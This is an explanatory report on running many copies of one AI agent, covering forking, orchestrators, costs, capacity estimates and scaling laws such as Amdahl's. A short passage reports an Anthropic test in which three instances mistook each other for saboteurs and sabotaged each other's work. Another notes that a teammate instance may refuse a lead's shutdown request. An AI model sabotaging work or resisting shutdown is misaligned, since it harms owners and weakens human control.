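# Running one AI agent as many copies: incentives, coordination and oversight

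## What it means to run many copies of one agent

An AI agent is a trained AI model set up with instructions and tools to carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running programs, and sending messages. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that computers can run many times at once. Anyone with one working agent can therefore run thousands of copies if they have enough money and computers. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a group of about 10,000 copies that worked simultaneously on a single mathematical problem.

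Employment, management and auditing developed around workers who are scarce, slow to train and different from one another, but copies of an agent are none of these. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic raised a related worry that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, while interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people.

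An instance is one running copy of an agent. Its context is the text of its instructions, the messages it has received and the record of its work so far. The owner is the person or organisation that starts the instances, pays for them and sets their goals. The provider is the company that supplies the model. A firm that pays to use Claude is an owner, and Anthropic is its provider. In the mathematics run, OpenAI was both. An orchestrator is an instance that divides up work, and a subagent is an instance that the orchestrator starts to do one part of it. A swarm is a group of instances that interact with each other, with or without a leader.

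### What the copies share

All instances of an agent run on the same weights, and running them does not change the weights. Whatever an instance finds out goes only into its own context. If one instance discovers that a test is broken, another can waste hours on the same test unless a person or a program passes the information along.

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, their underlying model and their scaffolding, which is the software and instructions around the model. Instances that match in all three tend to act alike and even make the same mistakes, but they do not act identically. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) notes that agents take different steps from one run to the next even with the same prompt.

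Each instance also has its own tools and permissions, so an owner can let one copy edit files and another only read them. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents for Claude Code, a program that runs Claude as a coding agent, a new subagent normally starts with its own instructions, a message describing the task, the project's standing rules and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not have the conversation that led to the task or the files the orchestrator has already read, so the task message has to include anything else the subagent needs.

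A fork, by contrast, is a new instance that begins with a copy of another instance's whole record. In an example from Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, an agent has analysed a program's login code, and the owner wants to try two ways of rebuilding it. The original continues with one method, while the fork, which has its own identifier, starts from the same analysis and tries the other. The original's record stays unchanged. Forking copies the conversation but not the files, so if both instances work in the same folder, each sees and can overwrite the other's edits. Owners avoid this with worktrees, which are separate working copies of the code. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends them for sessions that run side by side.

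| Way of starting | Context at the start | What becomes of the earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Instructions and a task message | Nothing; the new instance does not see it |
| Resumed | The full earlier record | It grows as the work continues |
| Forked | A copy of the full earlier record | It stays as it was, and the copy grows separately |

Companies other than Anthropic also offer forking. Warp's *Conversation forking* describes a typed command that forks a conversation and a variant that also shortens it. A proposal would add forking to the Agent Client Protocol, an open protocol for connecting software to agents. It was intended for a modest use, asking an agent for a summary without leaving the request in its context.

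### Fifty instances on Monday, five on Tuesday

Suppose a software firm has to update 50 small programs to work with a new database. On Monday morning, an engineer writes instructions for the job and corrects them until one instance of an AI agent handles one program well. The engineer then starts 49 more, so by lunchtime the firm has 50 instances with the same skill and the same corrected instructions. An employer who had trained one person to do the job well would need weeks or months to find and train a second.

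By early afternoon, the instance working on the billing program has read a hundred files and found two plausible ways to make the change. The engineer forks it into two instances, which both keep what it learned from the files and each try one approach. An employer can assign two approaches to two people, but can't have one person who has already done the reading try both at once. When one approach turns out better, the engineer stops the other instance and discards its work.

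By Tuesday, 45 of the programs pass their tests, and the firm stops the 45 instances that worked on them. It doesn't have to give them notice or find them other work. It also keeps what they learned, which it would lose if 45 employees left. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of Claude Code's subagents for 30 days by default, and an owner can resume a finished subagent with its full history. If a customer finds a fault on Thursday, the firm can bring back the instance that made the change.

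On Monday, one of the five instances still running mistook an outdated code comment for fact, and it has built on that error ever since. The engineer discards it and starts a fresh instance on the same program, which removes the error but also loses whatever was useful in the old context. Some practitioners start afresh on purpose. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes on a talk by Clement Pang about what he learned from spending six months building a system for running agents at scale. Pang found that code reviewers that had never seen the discussion behind a change regularly spotted an option the original agent had missed. His system also replaces long-running agents by starting a new one, having the two exchange what they know, and then shutting down the old one. This is one builder's experience, not a measurement, but it fits the way context works.

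Such a handover loses information that a fork keeps. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich followed a long-running experiment called the AI Village, where agents carry on from day to day using memory files that they summarise themselves. The summaries tended to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them, so agents in later sessions treated half-checked claims as settled.

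An owner can change the model in the middle of a job, whereas an employer can reassign staff but cannot upgrade the whole workforce mid-project. During its mathematics run, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems once the Navier–Stokes question looked promising, and it switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

The owner's control has practical limits. Stopping an instance does not restore files it has deleted or recall emails it has sent. By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running in a session. Anthropic lets owners raise that number and sets no limit on the total over a session, so "how many copies" can mean the number running at one moment or the number that ever ran, which can be far larger. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the instance leading a team asks a teammate to shut down,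 and the teammate may refuse and give a reason. The person at the keyboard can still stop the teammate by pressing a key.

### Three ways to arrange them

In the simplest arrangement, independent instances work on separate tasks. In *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes an afternoon in November 2025 when he used six terminal windows to run the same prompt on six of his software projects. On a much larger scale, OpenAI and two scientific partners ran thousands of agents at once on data from mouse brain cells, with each agent studying the effect of disrupting one gene. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that they finished in 32 minutes. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 scientific references, while the separate agents together cited more than 700. The number of references mainly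 measures breadth, but human experts who did not know which method produced each report also preferred the many agents' reports 75% of the time.

An orchestrator with subagents suits a job that has to be divided up before the work starts. In Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent reads the user's question, plans, starts three to five subagents to search at the same time, and writes up what they return. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the lead found them by splitting the list among subagents. A single agent searching one company after another failed. The lead has to divide the work clearly, because the subagents have little to go on except the task message. In early versions, the lead sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others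 duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The orchestrator can be an ordinary program instead of an instance. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a script, and a program runs it to start the subagents and collect their results. The intermediate results no longer fill up any instance's context, so one run can use dozens or hundreds of agents instead of a few at a time.

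Peers that share an environment divide the work among themselves. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, such instances share a task list and each has a mailbox. An instance that finishes a task takes the next free one, and file locking stops two instances from claiming the same task. One instance still leads, but the others can message each other directly.

Anthropic compared peers with independent instances in a search for security flaws in open-source software. The 45 peers received an identical prompt, had a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. With a model called Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write). Independent agents, each assigned its own stretch of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the peers found were outside the core code that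 the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to run both.

Large runs combine these arrangements. When OpenAI used agents to solve Navier–Stokes, it split them into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let agents exchange messages only within their own group. It then used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the run.

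### Same model, same owner, or both

"Copies of one AI" can mean instances that share a model or instances that share an owner, and people often don't say which they mean. Sharing a model makes instances behave alike, while sharing an owner usually means they serve the same interests.

In the software firm example, all fifty instances have one owner, which sets their goals, collects the benefit and can stop them all.

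Consumer products create instances of one model that have different owners. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, personal agents that connect to a user's email and accounts and act on them. Muse found that the writer's airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline for an extension. If the airline had answered with an agent running on the same model, two instances with identical weights would have bargained against each other for different owners. No single user controls more than a small fraction of these instances, and only the provider can change or withdraw the model for everyone.

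One owner can also run different models. The AI Village, run by a research initiative called AI Digest, has grown from four agents to 27. Kozobarich describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek working there in one group chat, each with its own virtual computer and memory. Anthropic's research assistant used the larger Claude Opus 4 as its lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents.

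Copies of one agent can have conflicting goals even when they have the same owner. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. They mistook one another for saboteurs and began to sabotage in return. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use, and the same conflict could easily arise in a large organisation whose departments start agents separately.

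### From a handful to thousands

In June 2025, state-of-the-art systems used a few subagents. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes started 50 for a simple question, which its engineers treated as a fault and corrected with rules about how many to use. That same month, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the AIs of the day to cavemen. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains that he meant they worked in isolation. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argued that hand-written roles for subagents would not last and that companies would train models to coordinate instead.

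Programmers meanwhile ran several agents by hand. One of them, Peter Steinberger, wrote in October 2025 that he kept three to eight going at once, most of them in the same folder. One reason for doing this was that each agent's context is limited. Willison put the usual limit at about a million tokens and said results were often better below 200,000. A second instance starts with its own empty context.

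The number of agents working together then rose quickly. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. One such project was a web browser built from scratch, which ran with visible glitches. Later that month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model trained to direct up to 100 subagents. In February Anthropic described a team of 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex in March. In May Anthropic offered customers runs of tens to hundreds of agents in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*.

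By the autumn, Epoch AI's forecast had largely come true at OpenAI. Understanding AI reports Brown as saying that the company now trains its models partly alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. The run of 10,000 agents came in September. Brown had no evidence that the problem needed so many and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs cost so much. Ordinary users can start much smaller groups with little effort. In One Useful Thing, a two-sentence request for article ideas led Codex to start three agents, and a few sentences outlining three teams led it to start thirteen. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a single typed command starts a group of named agents with a shared message board and a verifier to check their work.

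## What another copy costs and when it pays to add one

Training a model is a fixed cost, the same whether one instance runs afterwards or ten million. Each additional instance has a marginal cost, which is mostly time on computer chips. In March 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote for the research group Epoch AI that training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while a few dozen are enough to run it.

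Even those few dozen chips can serve many instances at once, because the instances share one set of weights and each needs extra memory mainly for its own context. The chips keep the results of processing that context in memory, in a KV cache, so they don't have to repeat the calculation for every new token. Epoch AI lists 20.7 terabytes of fast memory for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and each instance's cache takes up 20 gigabytes, the rack has room for about 935 instances, and adding the 900th takes no more memory than adding the second.

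Most owners don't pay for training directly. They pay the provider by the token, at a price that has to cover some of the training cost. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a programming task that takes an engineer an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for the engineer. Owners also have a small fixed cost, such as the engineer's pay for the morning spent correcting the instructions in the earlier example, but the other 49 instances reused those corrections at no extra cost.

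### Train once, deploy many

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this cost structure gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that a provider with twice the computing power can get more than twice the output. Running twice as many copies doubles output, and training the model with twice as much computing power makes each copy more productive. Human economies get a similar benefit from research, because more people means more inventors, but they can't educate one worker at enormous expense and then copy the result.

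Their derivation is short. Let T be the computing spent on training, I the computing spent on running the model (inference), and f(T, I) the output. They make two assumptions:

- Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference.
- Training and inference can replace each other at a steady rate. If the provider divides training by x, it can restore the old output by multiplying inference by x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

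Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(1, I × T^c), which by the first equation equals g(1) × I × T^c. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c, and doubling both kinds of computing multiplies it by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Output quadruples if c is 1, grows by a factor of about 2.8 if c is 0.5, and more than doubles for any c above zero.

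Two known techniques support the second assumption. In distillation, a developer spends more on training to teach a small model from a large model's answers, which makes each later answer cheaper. In repeated sampling, the developer spends less on training and more on each answer, by having a weaker model make many attempts and a checker pick the best one.

These trades between training and inference usually work over only a few orders of magnitude, but the formula puts no limit on them. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the provider never needs extreme trades. If it doubles training and inference together, the ratio between them doesn't change, and the result holds as long as the trade works within a fixed band around that ratio. They claim that increasing returns last for some number of doublings, and accept that they must stop eventually. For example, producing a token takes at least about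 one arithmetic operation, so efficiency can't rise forever. They also hold prices constant, although a large increase in AI output would lower the price of whatever the AI produced.

The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much is safer across a whole market, where millions of instances do unrelated jobs, than within a single project, where copies can duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The increasing returns also depend on doubling the training as well as the number of copies. An owner who rents a model and pays for twice as many instances doubles I but not T, so even on these assumptions the owner's output only doubles.

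Erdil and Besiroglu also apply the formula to an imaginary economy in which AIs make computer chips that are all used to train and run AIs. Each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles accumulated training, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. They call the model unrealistic because its chips never wear out and its output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

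### When to stop adding instances

Adding an instance is worthwhile for the owner as long as the value of its extra output exceeds the combined cost of computing and of reviewing, merging and repairing its work. That value can be far below the average per instance, because the first instances get the most useful tasks.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests why running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent beats a person at improving a program on a budget of $1,000. Agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. METR compares the work to picking apples. Once the agent has picked the apples it can reach, it finds few more on a second run, while a person can still reach others.

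METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. It then had agents built on several models try to improve a March 2026 record in six expensive runs. After more than $10,000 of spending, agents outperformed people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. A sensible owner would switch to people even earlier, once the next dollar buys more from a person than from the agent. METR's setup was wasteful, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubted that a cheaper setup would raise the final speed much. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70% of the contributions good enough to merge.

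The rule also depends on what another instance costs, which the computing bill can understate. Suppose a firm uses instances to fix small faults in its software, one fix per instance per day. It makes the most valuable fixes first. Each is worth $10 less than the one before; the tenth is worth $400 and the twentieth $300. Computing costs $40 per instance. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends an hour reviewing each fix. Merging and repair cost $2 for the first instance, $4 for the second and so on, because the more changes are made to the same code at once, the more they conflict.

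| Instance added | Value of its fix | Computing | Review | Merging and repair | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $400 | $40 | $100 | $20 | +$240 |
| 20th | $300 | $40 | $100 | $40 | +$120 |
| 30th | $200 | $40 | $100 | $60 | $0 |
| 40th | $100 | $40 | $100 | $80 | −$120 |
| 45th | $50 | $40 | $100 | $90 | −$180 |

If the firm counts only computing costs, it will add the fortieth instance, which produces $100 of value for $40, and continue to 45. When all costs are counted, the thirtieth only breaks even, so the firm should stop at 29. Running 45 instead makes it $1,440 a day worse off, even though each instance produces more value than its computing cost.

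Cheaper computing hardly changes this. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 13 each year, measured by the cost of answering a hard multiple-choice science question. If the firm's computing cost fell that far, from $40 to about $3, the right number of instances would rise only from 29 to 33. Halving the review time instead would raise it to 34, so the firm would do better to invest in automatic tests than to wait for a price cut. Copies therefore pay best where checking costs little, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

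### When someone else bears part of the cost

Now suppose the same firm sends its fixes to an open-source project, where volunteers do the reviewing, merging and repair. The firm pays only for computing, so it does best with 45 instances. Compared with running 29, it gains $1,360 a day, while the volunteers do an extra $2,800 worth of work. Economists call this an external cost. It can arise without anyone in the firm being careless or malicious, and it can also arise inside a company when one department starts the instances and another has to check their output.

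Congestion works in a similar way. If a thousand owners share a service that is close to its limit, one more instance slows all the others a little. If those delays cost $60 in total, the owner who started the instance bears only about six cents of that. That owner will therefore spend $40 on computing to get output worth $41, even though the owners as a group lose $59.

InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that very heavy use has at times led companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their models. Gartner expects this pressure to grow, forecasting that a large company could go from about 15 agents in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028. Limits protect other customers, but a uniform limit blocks valuable instances along with worthless ones. Charging more at busy times would lead owners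 to drop their least valuable instances first.

### Estimating how many instances could run

The basic calculation of how many copies can run divides the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. Both numbers are hard to estimate, and people also disagree about what to count.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could deploy, by comparing the tokens its models produced with the tokens a person "processes" in a working day. It estimated the models' daily output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day and gave about 20 trillion tokens. Combining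 the two gave an estimate of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then converted the token total into an equivalent number of human workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

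The interval is so wide that this is at most an estimate of scale. It also applies only to tasks that the models could already do, so Epoch AI did not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. An older method divides the same chips' computing power by a guess at what the human brain uses, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted running sessions instead of tokens. They used projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many GPUs manufacturers could build. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each GPU could run at once, and got tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million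 full-time employees.

Owners may not want to pay for that many instances, even if there is room for them. Li and Bye calculated that using only a fifth of this computing to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or chips will stand idle. Construction delays could also keep some of the hardware out of use.

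### Capacity grows, and so does the work per task

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li reported that this capacity, which he called agentic inference capacity, grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary chip performance grew 2.6 times.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes how Epoch AI modelled the number of agent requests that AI chips could serve at once. It compared all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Each request had a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Under that load, memory and data transfer speed matter as much as arithmetic, which is why newer chips did so well. One GB300 had eight times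 the modelled capacity of an H200, an earlier Nvidia chip.

The growth could be between 4.2 and 5.1 times, because shipments are uncertain. This range is based on what the hardware could do in theory. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

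More computing capacity does not always allow proportionally more instances, because each instance may use more of it, for example by thinking longer. If a model writes ten times as many tokens before it answers, the same chips finish roughly a tenth as many tasks. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate already included this effect, ranging from 2.4 to 24 million workers because it assumed a tenfold range in tokens per task. If capacity grew 4.6 times in a year but the average task also came to need 4.6 times as much computing, the chips could handle no more tasks than before.

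Larger models and longer contexts also take up more memory. Li and Bye found that their projected hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Measured in working hours, that is 11 to 57 times what the same chips could supply with the most capable models. A system can also run fewer agents when each must respond faster. NVIDIA describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that counts how many agents a system can run while each still responds fast enough. On that test, NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for its GB300 systems as for the H200, though it chose which result to advertise.

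Owners may well prefer to use more computing per instance, because one instance that thinks for longer and solves a problem is worth more than ten quick ones that all get it wrong. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. Huang sells the chips and gave no method, but his estimate is consistent with agents using more computing.

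### How many agents OpenAI's researchers run

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the top 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to more than two and a half agents working around the clock. These users work for the provider, so they have easier access to agents than most owners.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, as of mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. Fortune (2026) noted that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly.

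By October the total had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the middle of the month, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least 16. These numbers need some care because, in its September post, OpenAI counted each day's peak and included subagents. A researcher who gave one job to an agent that started three others would count as running four.

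Spending on agents rose even as AI prices fell. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers value the agents as a whole highly, but they don't show whether a sixteenth agent is worth running for someone who already has fifteen.

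Whether another copy is worth adding depends partly on how much human work it creates. By October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A researcher with 16 agents writing serving code would therefore have far more to repair than one with 16 agents monitoring training runs, though their computing bills might be the same.

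## How much faster many copies finish a job

The 50 programs in the earlier example were separate jobs, so 50 instances could work on them without waiting for one another. A single large job is harder to divide. Someone has to plan it before the parts can start, some parts need the results of others, and someone has to combine the parts at the end. These steps limit how much sooner the job finishes when the owner adds instances. Computer scientists worked out how strict this limit is long before AI agents existed.

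### The part that one instance has to do alone

Suppose a job takes one instance ten hours. One of those hours goes on planning and final assembly, which instances can't split between them. Any number of instances can share the other nine hours of work equally. With N instances, the job takes 1 + 9/N hours. Sixteen instances finish in about 1 hour and 34 minutes, which is 6.4 times as fast as one. The job always takes more than an hour, so no number of instances can make it ten times as fast.

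To put this generally, let p be the share of the work that instances can do in parallel, and let the job take one instance a time of 1. The undivided part takes 1 − p however many instances there are, and the parallel part takes p/N. The speed-up S(N) is the old time divided by the new one:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). That limit is 10 if p is 0.9, and only 2 if p is 0.5. Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, although Amdahl (1967) made the argument without an equation. At the time, about 40% of the instructions that computers executed went to managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that parallel processors could raise output by five to seven times at most.

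The first few instances provide most of the gain. In the ten-hour job, nine instances work five times as fast as one, which is half the maximum speedup. An owner with 16 instances could save at most another 34 minutes by adding more, but could save 30 minutes by halving the time spent on planning and assembly.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with more processors usually take on a bigger job rather than run the same one. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with an undivided share of 0.4–0.8% ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The results are consistent with the formula because Gustafson compared the time taken by 1,024 processors with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged job. Measured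 this way, the speed-up for a team of N instances is N − s(N − 1), where s is the share of the team's time spent on undivided work. With 16 instances and an s of 0.1, the speed-up is 14.5.

Which formula matters to an owner depends on whether the extra instances are meant to do a larger job or to finish a fixed one sooner. OpenAI's run on mouse brain cells gave each agent one gene, so a study of twice as many genes could have used twice as many agents. Amdahl's limit applies to an owner who needs one program rewritten by tonight, because the size of that job is fixed.

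### Uneven pieces

Amdahl's law also assumes that instances can split the parallel work into equal pieces. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a task where they couldn't, which was to build the processor, graphics, audio and system components of an old-fashioned games console. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 27.0 minutes. Two took 20.9 minutes, with one building the graphics and system components while the other built the processor and then the audio. Four instances, each building one component, took 7.5 minutes.

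No single value of p fits these times. The time for two instances implies that about 45% of the work was parallel, and the time for four implies 96%. Two instances gained little because the components did not divide evenly between them, and the job lasted until the slower instance finished. This is one task, chosen to illustrate a method, but it shows why an owner can't work out how long four instances would take by timing two.

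The finishing time depends on the longest branch of the work, so more subagents won't shorten a job if one branch is much longer than the rest. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) makes this point about research agents. It also warns about a common measure of speed-up, which divides the total work of all the subagents by the length of the longest branch. By that measure, ten subagents that all run the same search achieve a tenfold speed-up, although the user waits as long as they would for one.

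Splitting a job also adds work, because each instance has to read material that another has already read, and someone has to make the pieces fit together. *SquidAgent* (2026) therefore runs a group of tasks in parallel only if doing them one after another would take longer than the slowest task plus the time for re-reading and combining the pieces. If that extra work takes 25 minutes, three 20-minute tasks are worth running in parallel, because they take 45 minutes instead of 60, but three 10-minute tasks are not, because they take 35 minutes instead of 30. The system estimates task times from the number of tokens each task should produce, since real times vary with the load on the provider's servers.

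### When more instances slow the job down

In Amdahl's formula an extra instance never does any harm. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes a law in which it can. Take again a job that one instance finishes in a time of 1, so that an even split among N instances would take 1/N. Gunther's law adds two delays. Instances wait for things that only one of them can use at a time, such as a shared test machine, which adds a(N − 1)/N. Each instance also has N − 1 others whose changes it must keep up with, which adds b(N − 1). Dividing 1 by the total time gives the speed-up:

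S(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

If b is zero, this is Amdahl's law with a equal to 1 − p. If b is above zero, the time spent keeping the copies consistent grows as N rises, while the benefit of splitting the work shrinks. The speed-up peaks when N is √((1 − a)/b) and then falls. The table uses illustrative values of 0.05 for a and 0.001 for b.

| Instances | Speed-up with waiting only | Speed-up with waiting and the cost of consistency |
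|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |

The job finishes fastest with about 31 instances, and a hundred instances take longer than ten. Keeping four instances consistent with each other adds hardly any time, so a trial with a small team would give little warning of the delay in larger ones.

In *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, a program that runs business applications. They got about 0.18 for a and 0.0005 for b, which puts the peak at around 42 simultaneous users. They call the decline beyond the peak "negative return on investment" and consider it normal in real applications. Searches that only read data involve neither waiting nor keeping data consistent, tasks that need exclusive access to something involve waiting, and updating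 shared records involves both. Gunther compares the work of keeping data consistent to Brooks' law, a rule of software management that adding people to a late project makes it later.

The law gives the shape of the curve, but an owner has to time teams of several sizes to find a and b. With two adjustable numbers, the formula can fit many sets of measurements even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The best test of these ideas on AI agents so far covers Amdahl's law and leaves Gunther's for later work.

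### Teams of one to five

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five instances on sets of 20 small programming tasks. Each set made up one project: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, or a program that draws a picture. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and every combination ran five times.

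The projects came in three versions, which differed in how far the tasks depended on each other:

| Version | Structure of the 20 tasks | Assumed p | Amdahl's limit for five instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 independent of each other | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 in a chain, 10 independent | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 dependent on each other | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each instance its tasks in advance. As predicted, teams gained most on highly parallel projects, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on serial ones. Even on the highly parallel projects, the overall speed-up was 2.19, clearly below Amdahl's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone were statistically indistinguishable from the limit.

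In the second experiment, the instances chose their own tasks and discussed the choice with each other. The median speed-up across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team took longer than one instance working alone. Instances overwrote each other's files, started tasks before the code they needed existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Choosing freely did let fast instances pick up work that slow ones hadn't reached. The median gap between the slowest instance and the average fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42, but this was far too little to offset the time lost to these problems.

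The teams also used more tokens, because their instances read, wrote and sent messages while they waited. An instance that only waits uses no tokens, so Amdahl's limit alone would limit the speedup without adding to the owner's bill. On serial projects, teams with pre-assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as one instance, on average, and were 1.13 times as fast. When teams chose their own tasks, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

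The researchers had built the projects and knew every dependency, so dividing up the work took none of the pre-assigned teams' time. In most real jobs, an orchestrator would have to discover the dependencies first, and that work isn't split among the copies. The self-organised teams may look worse here than they would on a large project, because a few messages take up a much larger share of a short task than of one that lasts for days.

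### The same budget split more ways

Owners also add instances hoping for better results, but differences in token use make it hard to compare a team with a single instance. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) notes that a run with subagents can cost several times as much as a single agent. It also cites Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the performance of its multi-agent research system. A team that outperforms one instance may therefore do so mostly because it used more tokens.

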